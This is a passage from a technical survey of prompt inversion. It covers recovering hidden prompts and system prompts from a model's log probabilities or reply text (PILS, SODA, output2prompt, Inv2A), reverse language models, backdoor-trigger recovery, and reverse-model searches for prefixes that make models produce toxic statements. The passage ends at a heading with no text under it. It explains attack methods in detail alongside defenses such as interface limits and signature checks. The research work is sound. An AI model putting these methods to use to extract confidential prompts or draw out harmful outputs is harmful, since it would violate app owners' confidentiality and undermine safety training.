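An outside attacker usually doesn't know W, but doesn't need to. The D differences equal Ah, where A is an unknown matrix that stays the same for every prompt, and the inverse can learn to work with Ah as easily as with h. No information is lost as long as the equations are independent. Some tokens have nearly identical rows in W, so Nazir and colleagues used D + 100 randomly chosen tokens to be safe. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimated that PILS needs about 4,600 log probabilities per step, compared with 100,277 for logit-to-text. An attacker could therefore collect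 21 steps with fewer log probabilities than logit-to-text needs for one.

### Why several steps help

If different prompts almost never share a hidden state, the first vector is in principle enough to identify the prompt. Later vectors make the prompt easier to recover, because some parts of it may not affect the output until well into the reply. The table gives the percentage of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that each method recovered exactly. The inverses were trained only on the general instructions, so the code requests and the conversations, which came from a dataset by Anthropic, test how well they work on unfamiliar prompts.

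| Inverse | General instructions | Code requests | Anthropic conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-to-text, optimized for this target | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| PILS, 1 step | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| PILS, 16 steps | 40.5 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
| PILS, trained on 16 steps and tested on 32 | 45.4 | 56.7 | 9.9 |
| PILS, trained on 32 steps and tested on 64 | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

With one step, PILS did no better than the older method on average, so the improvement comes from the extra steps. For code requests, Nazir and colleagues report a rise from 17% to 60%, where the 17% is from an inverse that uses only text. Logit-to-text recovered 8%. PILS also improved when given more steps than it was trained on, which alone more than doubled exact recovery on code requests. The gains were much smaller on Llama 3 Instruct, a newer model, where PILS recovered 33% of general instructions and 5% of the conversations.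 Nazir and colleagues suspect that Meta's more thorough safety training made the newer model harder to invert, but they did not test this.

Part of the improvement comes from replies that repeat the prompt. Nazir and colleagues followed one inversion step by step and found that the inverse could not recover the word "afraid" until the reply contained "fear". Base models often repeat a prompt word for word, while chat models tend to paraphrase it. On the base Llama 2, an inverse that used only the reply's text recovered 41% of prompts exactly, compared with 51% for PILS. On the chat model, it recovered only 21%, while PILS again recovered 51%. The probabilities therefore contribute most when the reply doesn't quote the prompt.

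Hidden system prompts are the most obvious target for this attack, but PILS recovers them poorly. On two public collections of system prompts, it scored 8 and 11 on BLEU and 38 and 34 on token F1. On general instructions, it scored 79 on BLEU and 89 on token F1. Nazir and colleagues attribute the low scores to training that discourages models from revealing system prompts. The inverse model's unfamiliarity with system prompts is probably also part of the reason, because fine-tuning it on only 50 examples from each collection raised token F1 to 51 and 44. An attacker with thousands of realistic system prompts might do considerably better.

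PILS also needs training data from the target itself. Nazir and colleagues applied an inverse to a model with a different vocabulary by using the tokens both models share to estimate an equivalent hidden state. When they moved an inverse from Llama 2 Chat to Mistral 7B Instruct, it scored a token F1 of 38 on general instructions, compared with 61 for the text-only inverse. PILS seems to depend on details of one model's probabilities that don't carry over to another.

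### Searching for the exact prompt

A trained inverse gives its best guess even when that guess is wrong. An investigator with the model's weights can instead search for a prompt that reproduces the output, and check each candidate by running the model. Skapars, Manino and colleagues at Manchester developed such searches to deal with forged outputs.

Their 2024 paper gives the example of a quiz program that supposedly told a family "Your face is ugly". Searching for any prompt that makes this sentence likely is a poor way to find the real one. With GPT-2 as the target, the innocent prompt "Your face is pretty." gave the insult a probability of about 6 in a million, while a string of unrelated words and symbols gave it 39%.

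The same thing happened in a larger test, on 30 prompts and replies from real chats. A genetic search that started from copies of the reply found a prompt at least as effective as the original in 99% of cases, but it never found the original. When the search started from the guesses of a trained inverse, it made them less similar to the true prompts. Running the search for 40 hours also produced no exact recoveries.

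Skapars and colleagues therefore turned to probabilities in *GPT, But Backwards*. Suppose the investigator has a reply y and the probabilities that the model computed while writing it. The search looks for the prompt x′ that minimizes the total mismatch

Φ(x′) = Σᵢ d( p(· | x′, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁), p(· | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) )

where x is the unknown original and d measures the distance between two distributions. The investigator does not need x to compute this, because the second distribution is the recorded one. The original prompt has a mismatch of zero, and in practice no other prompt does.

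If only the text is available, the search has to assume greedy decoding. It then measures how far each token of the reply was from being the model's first choice:

Φ(x′) = Σᵢ [ maxₐ p(a | x′, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) − p(yᵢ | x′, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) ]

This is also zero for the original prompt, but it is zero for every other prompt that leads to the same text.

The search algorithm SODA replaces each unknown token with a weighted mixture of every token in the vocabulary. The weights are continuous, so the program can compute which way to adjust them to reduce the mismatch between the model's next-token probabilities and the target ones. After every adjustment, it replaces each mixture with its highest-weighted token, runs the model on the result and stops if the mismatch is zero. To avoid getting stuck, SODA shrinks the scores that determine the weights a little at each step, regularly clears the optimizer's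 memory of earlier steps, and restarts from random values every 1,500 steps. Without the shrinking, exact recovery dropped from 79.5% to 20%.

The next table gives the percentage of random prompts that SODA recovered exactly from the full probabilities for one output token, with up to 100,000 steps per prompt.

| Target | Vocabulary | 1 token | 4 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
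| TinyStories, 33 million parameters | 50,257 | 100 | 99.4 | 86.7 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2 Small, 85 million | 50,257 | 99.9 | 97.3 | 29.4 | 0.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 50,257 | 100 | 98.9 | 32.9 | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion | 151,936 | 99.9 | 87.2 | 11.1 | 0 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 151,936 | 100 | 74.1 | 2.9 | 0 |

Skapars and colleagues conclude that prompt length and vocabulary size matter more than the number of parameters. The results for the two GPT-2 models support this, but the larger Qwen model was clearly harder to invert than the smaller one, and five models are too few to settle the question.

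Ordinary sentences are easier to recover than random tokens. In tests on the TinyStories model with excerpts of up to ten tokens, SODA recovered 96% of those from children's stories like the ones the model had trained on and 88% of those from Reddit comments. With 100 restarts, it found some prompts of up to 17 tokens. System prompts are often hundreds of tokens long, so SODA poses little threat to them at present. In a test on texts of 15 to 24 tokens containing invented personal details, it recovered none of the texts exactly and less than 1% of the private tokens.

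In an experiment closer to testing a model before release, SODA was run on a model in which other researchers had planted backdoors, so that certain strings of words triggered insults or destructive computer commands. SODA recovered six of these triggers exactly, each in under 1,000 steps. However, it started from the probabilities that the model produces after the trigger, which a developer who doesn't know the trigger would not normally have. The result is therefore more relevant to investigating an incident than to finding a backdoor nobody has noticed.

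### Checking a reported output

A match is less reliable the more often the search returns wrong prompts that fit equally well. With full probabilities, Skapars and colleagues found no such false positives, even when they set SODA to look for a prompt of the wrong length. With text alone, for random prompts of up to three tokens, 98% of the matches SODA found were wrong when it had one token of the reply, 49% when it had ten, 15% when it had 25 and none when it had 50. Longer prompts probably require more of the reply to rule out false positives, because there are many more long prompts that might fit by chance. Recording just the top token's logit at each step eliminated false positives when there were two or more steps.

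An accusation usually consists of text, such as a screenshot, without the probabilities. A company that had stored the probabilities could generally have stored the prompt as well. The company can still search for a prompt that produces the text, but finding one proves very little, since the 2024 search succeeded 99% of the time by starting from the text. A match shows only that the model could have written the sentence for someone, perhaps someone who asked it to repeat an insult. The company would need the actual prompt to know whether the model wrote it in reply to an innocent quiz question. Failing to find a prompt is also weak evidence, for the reasons given earlier, unless the company can rule out every prompt someone might have used.

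*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) shows how a company can check whether a reply came from its model without knowing the prompt, if the reply comes with its probabilities. The check uses the same last layer that PILS exploits. Just before that layer, nearly all current models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length, which places it on the surface of a sphere in D dimensions. The layer then multiplies the hidden state by W, which stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipsoid whose shape is different for every model. To test a vector of log probabilities, the company reverses the multiplication and checks whether the result lies on the sphere.

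In tests on several open models, the vectors were always closest to the ellipsoid of the model that produced them, by several orders of magnitude. The check could also distinguish a finished model from a version saved slightly earlier in training. Forging a vector appears to require working out the ellipsoid from the model's outputs. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the queries alone would cost about $150,000. For a large model, the computation would take far longer than the queries, an estimated thousands of years at 70 billion parameters.

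The signature covers each vector separately, so a forger could collect genuine vectors from different replies and arrange them into a false one. Finlayson and colleagues suggest using an inverse model to detect this. The probabilities late in a reply contain information about the earlier text, so the inverse should reconstruct the first half from the second. If it assigns the first half a very low probability, someone has probably tampered with the sequence. They did not test this defense, and it would have to work for replies much longer than the prompts current inverses can recover.

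### What interface limits prevent

The simplest defense is to stop returning probabilities and remove the logit bias setting. This blocks both logit-to-text and PILS, but customers who use those features lose them. Companies have moved in this direction. In late 2025, Finlayson and colleagues described OpenAI as the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log probabilities, and only for a handful of models, although Skapars and colleagues also list documented options from Google and DeepSeek. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that log probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user could still get them from both models by turning reasoning off.

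Returning only the top few probabilities does not reliably hide the prompt. For random prompts of up to three tokens and 25 tokens of reply, SODA recovered 86% from the top five logits at each step, compared with 96% from all of them. Recovery therefore doesn't always require the missing probabilities, although the trained inverse from Morris and colleagues worked poorly unless it had almost the whole vector. SODA needs the model's weights, so this risk mainly concerns companies that build products on open models and keep only their prompts secret.

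Customers who can ban tokens can also recover the order of hidden probabilities. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can ask for the top token, ban it, and repeat until the whole vocabulary is ranked. The paper shows that such rankings identify the model and approximately reveal its final layer. It doesn't try to recover prompts from them, so it isn't clear how much a ranking would help with that.

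Random sampling also reveals probabilities, because someone who can repeat a query many times can estimate them by counting how often each token appears. This works well for common tokens, but a token with a probability of one in a hundred million would take hundreds of millions of queries to measure. Cutting off unlikely tokens before sampling hides their probabilities completely.

Later results contradict Morris and colleagues' conclusion that returning only text, with greedy decoding, was the one foolproof protection. SODA used 25 tokens of greedy text, without probabilities, to recover 15% of random prompts up to three tokens long. Suhail and colleagues' method proposes a prompt from a single text reply and doesn't require the target model's weights.

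## Training a model to recover the prompt from text alone

Anyone who can run the target model, or one that behaves like it, can train an inverse that needs only the text of its replies. The basic recipe has four steps:

1. Collect many prompts of the kind the hidden prompt is likely to be.
2. Run the target model on each prompt and save the replies.
3. Swap each pair, so that the reply becomes the input and the prompt becomes the answer.
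4. Train a second model to predict the prompt from the reply.

Step 4 trains the inverse model q to minimize the average of −log q(x|y) over all the pairs. Suppose "Bogota" appears 100 times among the replies: 60 times after a question about the capital of Colombia, 30 times after a crossword clue and 10 times after a request to repeat the word. The average is smallest when q gives these prompts probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With enough data and a large enough model, training therefore produces the posterior p(x|y), with the prompts from step 1 as its prior. Most researchers decode greedily, which in this example would always return the question about Colombia and be wrong 40% of the time. Some methods train on swapped pairs first and then use reinforcement learning.

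### Instruction backtranslation

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, used the same swap to make training data for chatbots. They started with 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and answers, and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA to predict the instruction from the answer. They then used this backward model to generate an instruction that each of 502,000 passages from web pages might answer. Training on the unfiltered pairs did not make a model better at following instructions, however many they used. Training helped only after they had a model rate the pairs for quality and threw out most of them. The strictest selection kept about 42,000.

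Nobody had written these passages in reply to an instruction, so there was no original instruction to recover, and the backward model only needed to find one that fit. A bad guess does little harm if a filter catches it. *HSS-Synth* (2026) describes a stricter filter, in which a language model answers the guessed instruction and the program keeps the pair only if the new answer agrees with the original text. *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (2025) argues that a small set of starting examples limits the variety of the instructions, which is another case of the inherited prior problem. *FineInstructions* (2026) instead takes about 18 million templates from real users' queries and fills them in from web documents to produce billions of pairs.

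### Output2prompt

*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) applied this approach to hidden prompts. Its method, output2prompt, is the text-only method that Nazir and colleagues compared with PILS. Output2prompt sends the target model only ordinary requests, so a company can't stop it by filtering out suspicious ones.

Output2prompt reads 64 replies to the same hidden prompt, because a single reply often leaves out part of the prompt or adds something misleading. In one example, the prompt was a multiple-choice question about nonrenewable resources. One reply began "Of the options given", which reveals that the prompt listed options. Another gave the answer as "(D) Coal", although the question had only three options and no letters. As in the earlier worked example, the probabilities of independent replies multiply, so a prompt that explains all the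 replies fairly well beats one that explains one reply perfectly and the rest badly.

This helps only if the replies differ. Zhang and colleagues sampled them at a temperature of 1.5, which divides every logit by 1.5 before computing probabilities and makes unlikely tokens appear more often. Lowering the temperature to 1 reduced the BLEU score from 57 to 45. For system prompts, they got variety by sending four requests that each asked for 16 short items, such as questions a user might ask the app.

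Going from 64 replies to 256 raised BLEU only from 56.8 to 57.7 and slightly lowered embedding similarity. This plateau may be partly because the inverse model was trained only on sets of 64. Extra replies also can't reveal a part of the prompt that affects none of them.

A standard T5 encoder compares every token with every other, so reading 64 replies at once takes a lot of computation. With 64 tokens per reply, each layer makes 4,096², or about 17 million, comparisons. Output2prompt uses a sparse encoder, which processes each reply separately and needs only 64 × 64², or about 262,000. The decoder then reads all the encoded replies together as it writes the prompt. In a test with 16 replies, this cut memory use from 29.6 to 7.4 gigabytes and made training about four times as fast. Exact recovery fell from 25% to 21%, though Zhang and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy as slight. Averaging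 the encoded replies, which would have required less computation in the decoder, worked much worse.

Training the inverse took four hours on one graphics processor and used 30,000 prompts, whereas logit-to-text needed more than two million. The table shows how well the inverse recovered general instructions. The results for the last three models come from the inverse trained on Llama 2 Chat, with no further training.

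| Target | Embedding similarity | BLEU | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.7 | 67.7 | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 96.7 | 56.8 | 21.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 93.0 | 33.4 | 9.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 93.4 | 32.4 | 7.0% |
| Gemma 2B | 92.4 | 31.0 | 6.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the similarity scores that the inverse transfers well between models, but more than half of the exact recoveries disappear when the target model changes. The inverse still transfers much better than PILS. Nazir and colleagues suspect that this is because text contains so little information that an inverse has to learn general patterns, which also hold for other models.

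Similarity is a poor measure of how well prompts were recovered here. It is the same for the first two rows, although the inverse recovered twice as many prompts exactly in one as in the other. Nazir and colleagues left it out of their tests because it is nearly always high. A 2024 contest on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, showed that even a generic guess can score well. Participants had to recover the instructions that Google's Gemma had followed when rewriting texts, and the organizers scored them on a stricter form of embedding similarity. One participant's notes, *Iteration 09 mean prompt optimization*, record a score of 0.63 for always submitting the same vague request to improve the text and change its tone. A team that fine-tuned models for the task scored 0.657 and won a silver medal, according to *Silver Medal in Kaggle Competition*. The team had also tried adding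 generic text to its answers to raise the score. A fixed guess would do worse on more varied prompts, since every prompt in the contest was a request for a rewrite.

Output2prompt also does much worse on prompts unlike those it trained on. On conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, BLEU fell to 2.5, with almost no exact recoveries, while similarity was still 84. Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether the original and recovered prompts were likely to produce similar outputs. The answer was yes for 83% of the general instructions but only 44% of the shared conversations. Their claim that the method succeeds more than 75% of the time on new sets of prompts holds for only one of the four sets they tried without further training, a collection of role-playing prompts. GPT-4o's predictions of what the prompts would do are also weaker evidence than a closed-loop test. Suhail and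 colleagues, whose inverse predicts tokens backwards, report more word overlap than output2prompt but slightly lower similarity to the original prompts.

The system prompts that output2prompt recovers depend strongly on its training set. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 26,000 system prompts of about 200 tokens each, based on the names and descriptions of real apps. On held-out prompts from this set, output2prompt scored 37 on BLEU, and GPT-4o judged 99% of the recoveries similar to the originals. On system prompts from real apps, it scored 6 on BLEU, and GPT-4o judged 66% of the recoveries similar. The recovered prompts also stayed close to the training prompts in length, averaging 204 tokens when the originals averaged 433, and 173 when the originals averaged 108.

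### Inv2A: the target model as decoder

In output2prompt, T5, a small model, has to learn everything about how prompts relate to replies. Ye and colleagues argue that the target model has already learned most of this. Their method, Inv2A, published in November 2025, uses the target itself to write the prompt and trains only an encoder of about 110 million parameters. The target in their main experiments, Llama 2 Chat, has 7 billion parameters.

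Inv2A rests on two assumptions. The first, source invariance, is that different replies to one prompt share a meaning, so an encoder can map them to nearly the same internal vectors. The second, cyclic invariance, is that a model can get from replies back to prompts using the same internal vectors it uses to get from prompts to replies. Feeding replies straight back into the model gave very poor results, which Ye and colleagues attribute to noise that the encoder has to remove.

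The encoder, taken from T5, reads the reply, and a single added layer converts its output into vectors of the size that the target uses for words. The target receives these vectors in place of a typed prompt and generates its guess. Training has two phases:

1. **Alignment** teaches the encoder to give similar vectors to replies that came from the same prompt. For a reply y and another reply y⁺ to the same prompt, it minimizes −log [ exp(sim(y, y⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(y, y′)/τ) ]. Here sim is the inner product of the two encoded replies, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over replies to this prompt and to others. The loss is small when y is much closer to y⁺ than to replies from other prompts.
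2. **Reinforcement**, which despite its name is ordinary supervised training, uses swapped pairs. It trains the added layer alone on 20% of the pairs, then the layer and the encoder together on the rest.

Ye and colleagues tested Inv2A on nine datasets. Eight contain user prompts, including general instructions, programming tasks and mathematics questions, and the inverse received one reply per prompt. The ninth is the set of system prompts written by GPT-3.5, for which the inverse received eight replies per prompt. The table gives the average over the eight user datasets and the result for the system prompts. The similarity scores come from a newer embedding model than the one Zhang and colleagues used, so they can't be compared with those in the previous table.

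| Prompts | Method | BLEU | Embedding similarity | Judged similar by GPT-4o | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Output2prompt | 35.3 | 77.1 | 59.5% | 4.0% |
| User | GPT-4o, shown four examples | 26.8 | 75.3 | 65.4% | 4.3% |
| User | Inv2A | 41.8 | 82.1 | 74.5% | 10.4% |
| System | Output2prompt | 21.3 | 91.4 | 79.2% | 0% |
| System | GPT-4o, shown four examples | 11.0 | 82.6 | 72.8% | 0% |
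| System | Inv2A | 24.3 | 92.8 | 94.2% | 0.4% |

Output2prompt was given the same one or eight replies as Inv2A, so the comparison is fair, but it shows little about how output2prompt would do with its usual 64. Inv2A also needed only 20–30% as much training data to match output2prompt. An optional search added less than one BLEU point. In this search, the target model rewords the reply, and the program keeps the version whose recovered prompt best explains the original reply.

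### Does a model contain its own inverse?

Ye and colleagues support their second assumption with an experiment on GPT-2. They measured p(x|y), the probability the model assigned to the original prompt given the reply. This probability fell when they garbled the reply and rose when they trained the model to produce better replies. Training the model to predict prompts from replies also raised the probability of the replies given the prompts. They take these results as evidence that the mapping from prompts to replies and its inverse are linked.

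A simpler explanation for the results is that a model trained on a dataset learns its wording and common topics, which makes every prompt in the dataset more probable, whatever text comes before it. In a follow-up with Llama 2, half of the measured prompts came from the training set. A better test would check whether training raises p(x|y), the probability of prompt x given reply y, more than it raises the probability of the same prompt after an unrelated reply.

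Their evidence for source invariance has a similar gap. After training, the encoded replies to one prompt had an average similarity of 97, compared with 82 for the target's own word vectors. But they don't report the similarity between replies to *different* prompts, which may have risen too.

The most informative tests replaced parts of Inv2A. One version scored 35.2 on BLEU with the target model as its decoder, and 33.4 when Qwen2, a model from Alibaba, was used instead. If the target contained a special inverse of itself, the score should have dropped by far more than two points. Most of the benefit seems to come from using a large language model of any kind, because it has learned what sort of request usually leads to a given reply. On conversations from Anthropic's dataset, which differ from the training prompts, GPT-4o with four examples did about as well as Inv2A for most of the targets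 tested.

The encoder's role is also less clear in practice than in theory. Inv2A gives the target the original reply alongside the encoder's vectors, and without the reply the score drops to 16.5. When Ye and colleagues showed the target four examples instead of using the encoder, it scored 1.3. The vectors may therefore work partly as a learned instruction for using the reply, in addition to carrying any cleaned-up version of its meaning. Fine-tuning the target on swapped pairs, with no encoder, scored 26.5, so the target could learn the task to some extent without one.

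The setup of the main experiment may also have helped Inv2A. Ye and colleagues first fine-tuned the target on 50,000 examples from each of the eight datasets. Alpaca has only about 52,000 examples, so unless they held out the test prompts, the model that wrote the guesses had already trained on nearly all of them. Inv2A still beat output2prompt by 2 to 9 BLEU points on four other targets without this fine-tuning.

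The experiments are good evidence that a language model's general knowledge makes inversion easier, but weak evidence that its knowledge of *itself* does. The argument for self-inversion depends on the target's own p(y|x), which Inv2A uses only in the optional search.

### When a paraphrase is enough

Someone copying an app only needs a system prompt that makes a model behave in much the same way, not the original wording. Inv2A recovered only two of 500 system prompts exactly, but most of the others would probably give a usable imitation. Recovering the meaning is also enough for the method in *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026), in which a model reconstructs a question from its written reasoning and compares it with the real one to decide when to decline to answer. Approximate text can also be useful as training data. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris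 and Shmatikov (2026) reconstructed models' hidden reasoning with only moderate word overlap with the original, and other models still learned to reason better when trained on it.

A paraphrase can also lose an important detail. Ye and colleagues describe a system prompt for a chatbot that keeps elderly people company. The recovered version has the right name, role and tone, but leaves out the reminders to take medication. In another case, the user wanted a database search for names that start with "A", and the recovered prompt asked for names that contain "A". Both recoveries would score well on similarity, but they would be no use to an investigator who needs to know exactly what someone asked, or to an attacker looking for a name or a password.

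Instructions that apply only in rare circumstances are harder still. Zhang and colleagues describe a system prompt that tells a model to act as a historian, unless the user types "CHANGE", in which case it should become a technology forecaster. Call this prompt x₁, and the same prompt without the exception x₂. As long as nobody types the word, both produce the same replies with essentially the same probability, so

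p(x₁|y) / p(x₂|y) = p(x₁) / p(x₂)

The replies provide no evidence about the exception, and collecting more of them doesn't help. An inverse would return the plain historian prompt, since few system prompts contain such an exception. Even a reply from the forecaster would show only that something had triggered the second role. Unless the reply mentioned "CHANGE", the inverse would have to guess the trigger.

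## Language models that predict backwards

A reverse language model predicts each token from the tokens that come after it, so it can start from a reply and write backwards to the beginning of the prompt. To build one, researchers reverse the order of the tokens in every training text and train an ordinary language model on the result. Output2prompt and Inv2A, by contrast, both write the prompt from first word to last.

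### Two ways to factor the same probability

The probability of a text s with tokens s₁ to sₙ is usually written as a product that runs forwards, but a product that runs backwards gives the same number:

p(s) = p(s₁) × p(s₂|s₁) × … × p(sₙ|s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

p(s) = p(sₙ) × p(sₙ₋₁|sₙ) × … × p(s₁|s₂, …, sₙ)

*Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) gives the example of a language whose only texts are the 81 multiplications of two digits from 1 to 9, all equally likely. When "3×4=12" is read forwards, the 3 has a probability of 1/9, the 4 has a probability of 1/9, and the answer is certain, so the whole text has a probability of 1/81.

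A backward reader sees the final 2 first, and 12 of the 81 texts end in 2. Four of those 12 have the answer 12, one of those four has 4 as its second digit, and the first digit must then be 3. Multiplying these probabilities gives 12/81 × 4/12 × 1/4 × 1, which is again 1/81. After the reader has seen "12", the four possible pairs of digits are equally likely, which is the exact posterior over questions given the answer.

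The same holds for a prompt x followed by a reply y. The backward factors for the prompt's tokens multiply to p(x|y), so a perfect reverse model would sample prompts from the posterior one token at a time, without any search. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* that a text's total probability is the same for every fixed order of predicting its tokens, even a shuffled one. Their proof requires a marker before the first token to be predicted, whether the model runs forward or backward. Without it, a forward model doesn't predict the text's first token and a backward model doesn't predict its last, so their totals aren't comparable.

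### Inverting language or inverting one model

Even a perfect reverse model inverts only the distribution of its training text. A model trained on web pages predicts what people tend to write before a given passage, which may be very different from the prompts that would make a particular chatbot write that passage.

Suppose the reply is a polite refusal. On the web, such a sentence might usually follow a request to a shop or an office, so a reverse model might give an ordinary request a probability of 95% and a dangerous one 5%. Suppose also that a refusal is 100 times less likely from the chatbot than in web text after the ordinary request, and 40 times more likely after the dangerous one. If both kinds of request are as common among the chatbot's users as on the web, multiplying each probability by the matching ratio gives weights of 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 and 0.05 × 40 = 2, so the dangerous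 request has a posterior probability of 99.5%.

In general, the correction multiplies the reverse model's probability for each prompt by p_M(y|x) / p_L(y|x), where M is the target model and L is the language of the training text. It works only for prompts that the reverse model proposes. Another option is to fit the inverse to the target during training, as Li and colleagues do with their investigator agents. A reverse model can also learn from text that the target generated, so its training distribution is the target's.

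### Why trained models do worse backwards

Papadopoulos and colleagues trained pairs of models, identical except for direction, on web text and compared their losses. The loss is the average of −log p per token, so lower is better, and two perfect models would have the same loss. With 405 million parameters and texts of 256 tokens, the English models reached 2.880 forwards and 2.902 backwards, a gap of 0.76%. In French the gap was 2.65%, and forward models also had the lower loss in nine other languages.

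A difference of 0.022 per token makes a typical 256-token English passage about 280 times less probable under the reverse model. For a 20-token prompt, the factor would be only about 1.55 if the gap were spread evenly. Model size matters much more than direction at this scale, since the 405-million-parameter reverse model had a loss well below the 3.081 of a forward model with 162 million parameters.

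Bigger models are unlikely to remove the gap, though. The smallest English model, with 5 million parameters, predicted slightly better backwards than forwards, and the forward advantage then grew with every increase in size. It also grew as the texts got longer, which suggests that the advantage comes from connections between distant parts of a text.

Papadopoulos and colleagues built a new vocabulary from reversed text only as a check, and it made no difference. Luo, Xu and colleagues criticize the study for this, but their own experiment supports its finding. They trained 27 versions of GPT-2 on neuroscience papers, all with the same vocabulary. Passages that were hard for the forward models to predict were also hard for the backward models, with a correlation above 0.99, but the forward models did slightly better. Their advantage grew from 0.19 standard deviations at 124 million parameters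 to 0.67 at 774 million.

A reverse model can compare texts as well as a forward model even when its loss is higher. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (Luo, Ramscar and Love, 2024) tested whether models could tell real neuroscience abstracts from copies with altered results. Models trained on reversed text did as well as forward models despite their higher losses. The 2025 study corrected flaws in the earlier setup and also found no significant difference.

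Researchers agree less about the cause of the gap. In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained reverse models of 2 and 7 billion parameters on 435 billion tokens and also found higher losses than in matching forward models. They suggest that the words before a token are, on average, more informative about it than the words after. This can't be the reason, because the forward and backward products both equal p(s), so the average uncertainty per token is the same in both directions. The backward predictions must be harder to represent or to learn.

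*Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) makes the opposite mistake. It proves that the training objective gives a text and its reversal the same loss, and predicts that matched forward and backward training runs will look the same. But the proof reverses both the text and the direction in which the network reads it, and a network that reads reversed text from right to left is reading the original. The result therefore doesn't show that predicting previous tokens is as easy as predicting next ones.

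Papadopoulos and colleagues use an example from cryptography to show how a large difference can arise. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is believed to be very hard, even though the product determines them completely. The researchers trained a forward and a backward model on 100 million multiplications of two primes below 100,000, with the smaller prime first.

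| | Smaller prime | Larger prime | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model, forwards | 8.98 | 8.67 | 0 | 17.6 |
| Trained model, forwards | 8.98 | 8.67 | 4.55 | 22.2 |
| Perfect model, backwards | 0 | 0 | 17.64 | 17.6 |
| Trained model, backwards | 0.02 | 8.41 | 21.56 | 30.0 |

The numbers are losses summed over the digits of each part. The forward model learned to multiply, though imperfectly. The backward model learned almost nothing about factoring. Its loss of 8.41 on the larger prime corresponds to giving the correct one a probability of about 1 in 4,500, compared with 1 in 7,900 for a guess made without seeing the product. Once it had the product and the larger prime, it found the smaller one almost every time.

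Ordinary text contains few problems of this kind, so the average loss barely reflects performance on them. But if a target model can multiply large primes, a perfect inverse would have to factor their products, and no efficient method for that is known. A reverse model could therefore have a very low average loss and still fail when the target computed its reply from the prompt in a way that is hard to reverse.

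Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that a milder version of the same effect shaped human language. They consider functions that map one string of bits to another, where each output bit is a sum of some of the input bits. Such a function is sparse if each output bit depends on only a few input bits. Sparse functions are easier to learn, and their inverses are usually less sparse. Since people hear language forwards and pass on only what others can learn, language may have come to favor patterns that are simple in the forward direction. In a test on small artificial languages, forward models adapted slightly faster to sparse changes than backward models did. It is not yet known whether human languages have this structure.

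### Using a reverse model to guide a search

In 2023, Pfau and colleagues used a reverse model with 160 million parameters to look for text that would lead the open model Pythia-160m to produce toxic statements. The reverse model proposed tokens that might come before a toxic statement, and a beam search looked for prefixes that made Pythia-160m likely to produce that statement.

They compared this with GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), the leading attack at the time. GCG uses the target's gradients to shortlist replacements for individual tokens in a prompt, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. The search with the reverse model found prefixes that made the toxic continuations more probable under Pythia-160m than GCG's prefixes did. Its prefixes were also more likely to draw toxic responses from Llama 2, although the search had targeted Pythia. In another account of the work, Pfau and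 colleagues emphasize that the prompts were natural language, which GCG's generally are not.

These prefixes probably transferred because the reverse model proposes text that plausibly comes before a statement, and different language models learn much the same things about what follows what. GCG, by contrast, can exploit quirks of a single model. But a prefix that works on many models may reveal more about language than about the target, since toxic text tends to follow toxic text almost anywhere. A developer who wants to find the faults of one model needs prompts whose effect depends on that model. Pythia-160m was also not trained to refuse requests, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

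Nando Tezoh and colleagues use a reverse model as a starting point and let the target's probabilities decide which questions to keep. Their sampler uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution whose total is unknown:

1. The reverse model reads the answer y and writes a question x.
2. The program proposes an edited question x′. It replaces one or two tokens 60% of the time, inserts a token 20% of the time and deletes one 20% of the time. A forward or reverse model suggests the new tokens.
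3. The program accepts the edit with probability min(1, [p(y|x′) p(x′) Q(x|x′)] / [p(y|x) p(x) Q(x′|x)]), where Q(x′|x) is the chance of proposing x′ from x. Otherwise it keeps x.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times and returns the last question.

The rule favors edits that raise p(y|x)p(x) but sometimes accepts ones that lower it, which lets the sampler explore. The Q terms correct for some edits being proposed more often than others. After enough steps, the questions follow the target's posterior, regardless of the reverse model's initial mistakes.

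The sampler may not have run for long enough. It accepted only about 2% of the proposed edits, which Nando Tezoh and colleagues take as a sign that the runs started in a good region. They also report that runs using forward suggestions and runs using reverse suggestions ended in the same region. But all these runs started from the reverse model's questions, so they may have ended in the same region because none moved far.

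The reverse model clearly helped other search methods. A version of GCG that penalized improbable wording produced gibberish when it started from random tokens. When it started from the reverse model's questions, its wording was much closer to that of real questions, but its prompts also made the answer less likely. Unmodified GCG also produced more fluent prompts when it started from these questions, though they were still far less natural than real questions.

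### What backward scores add

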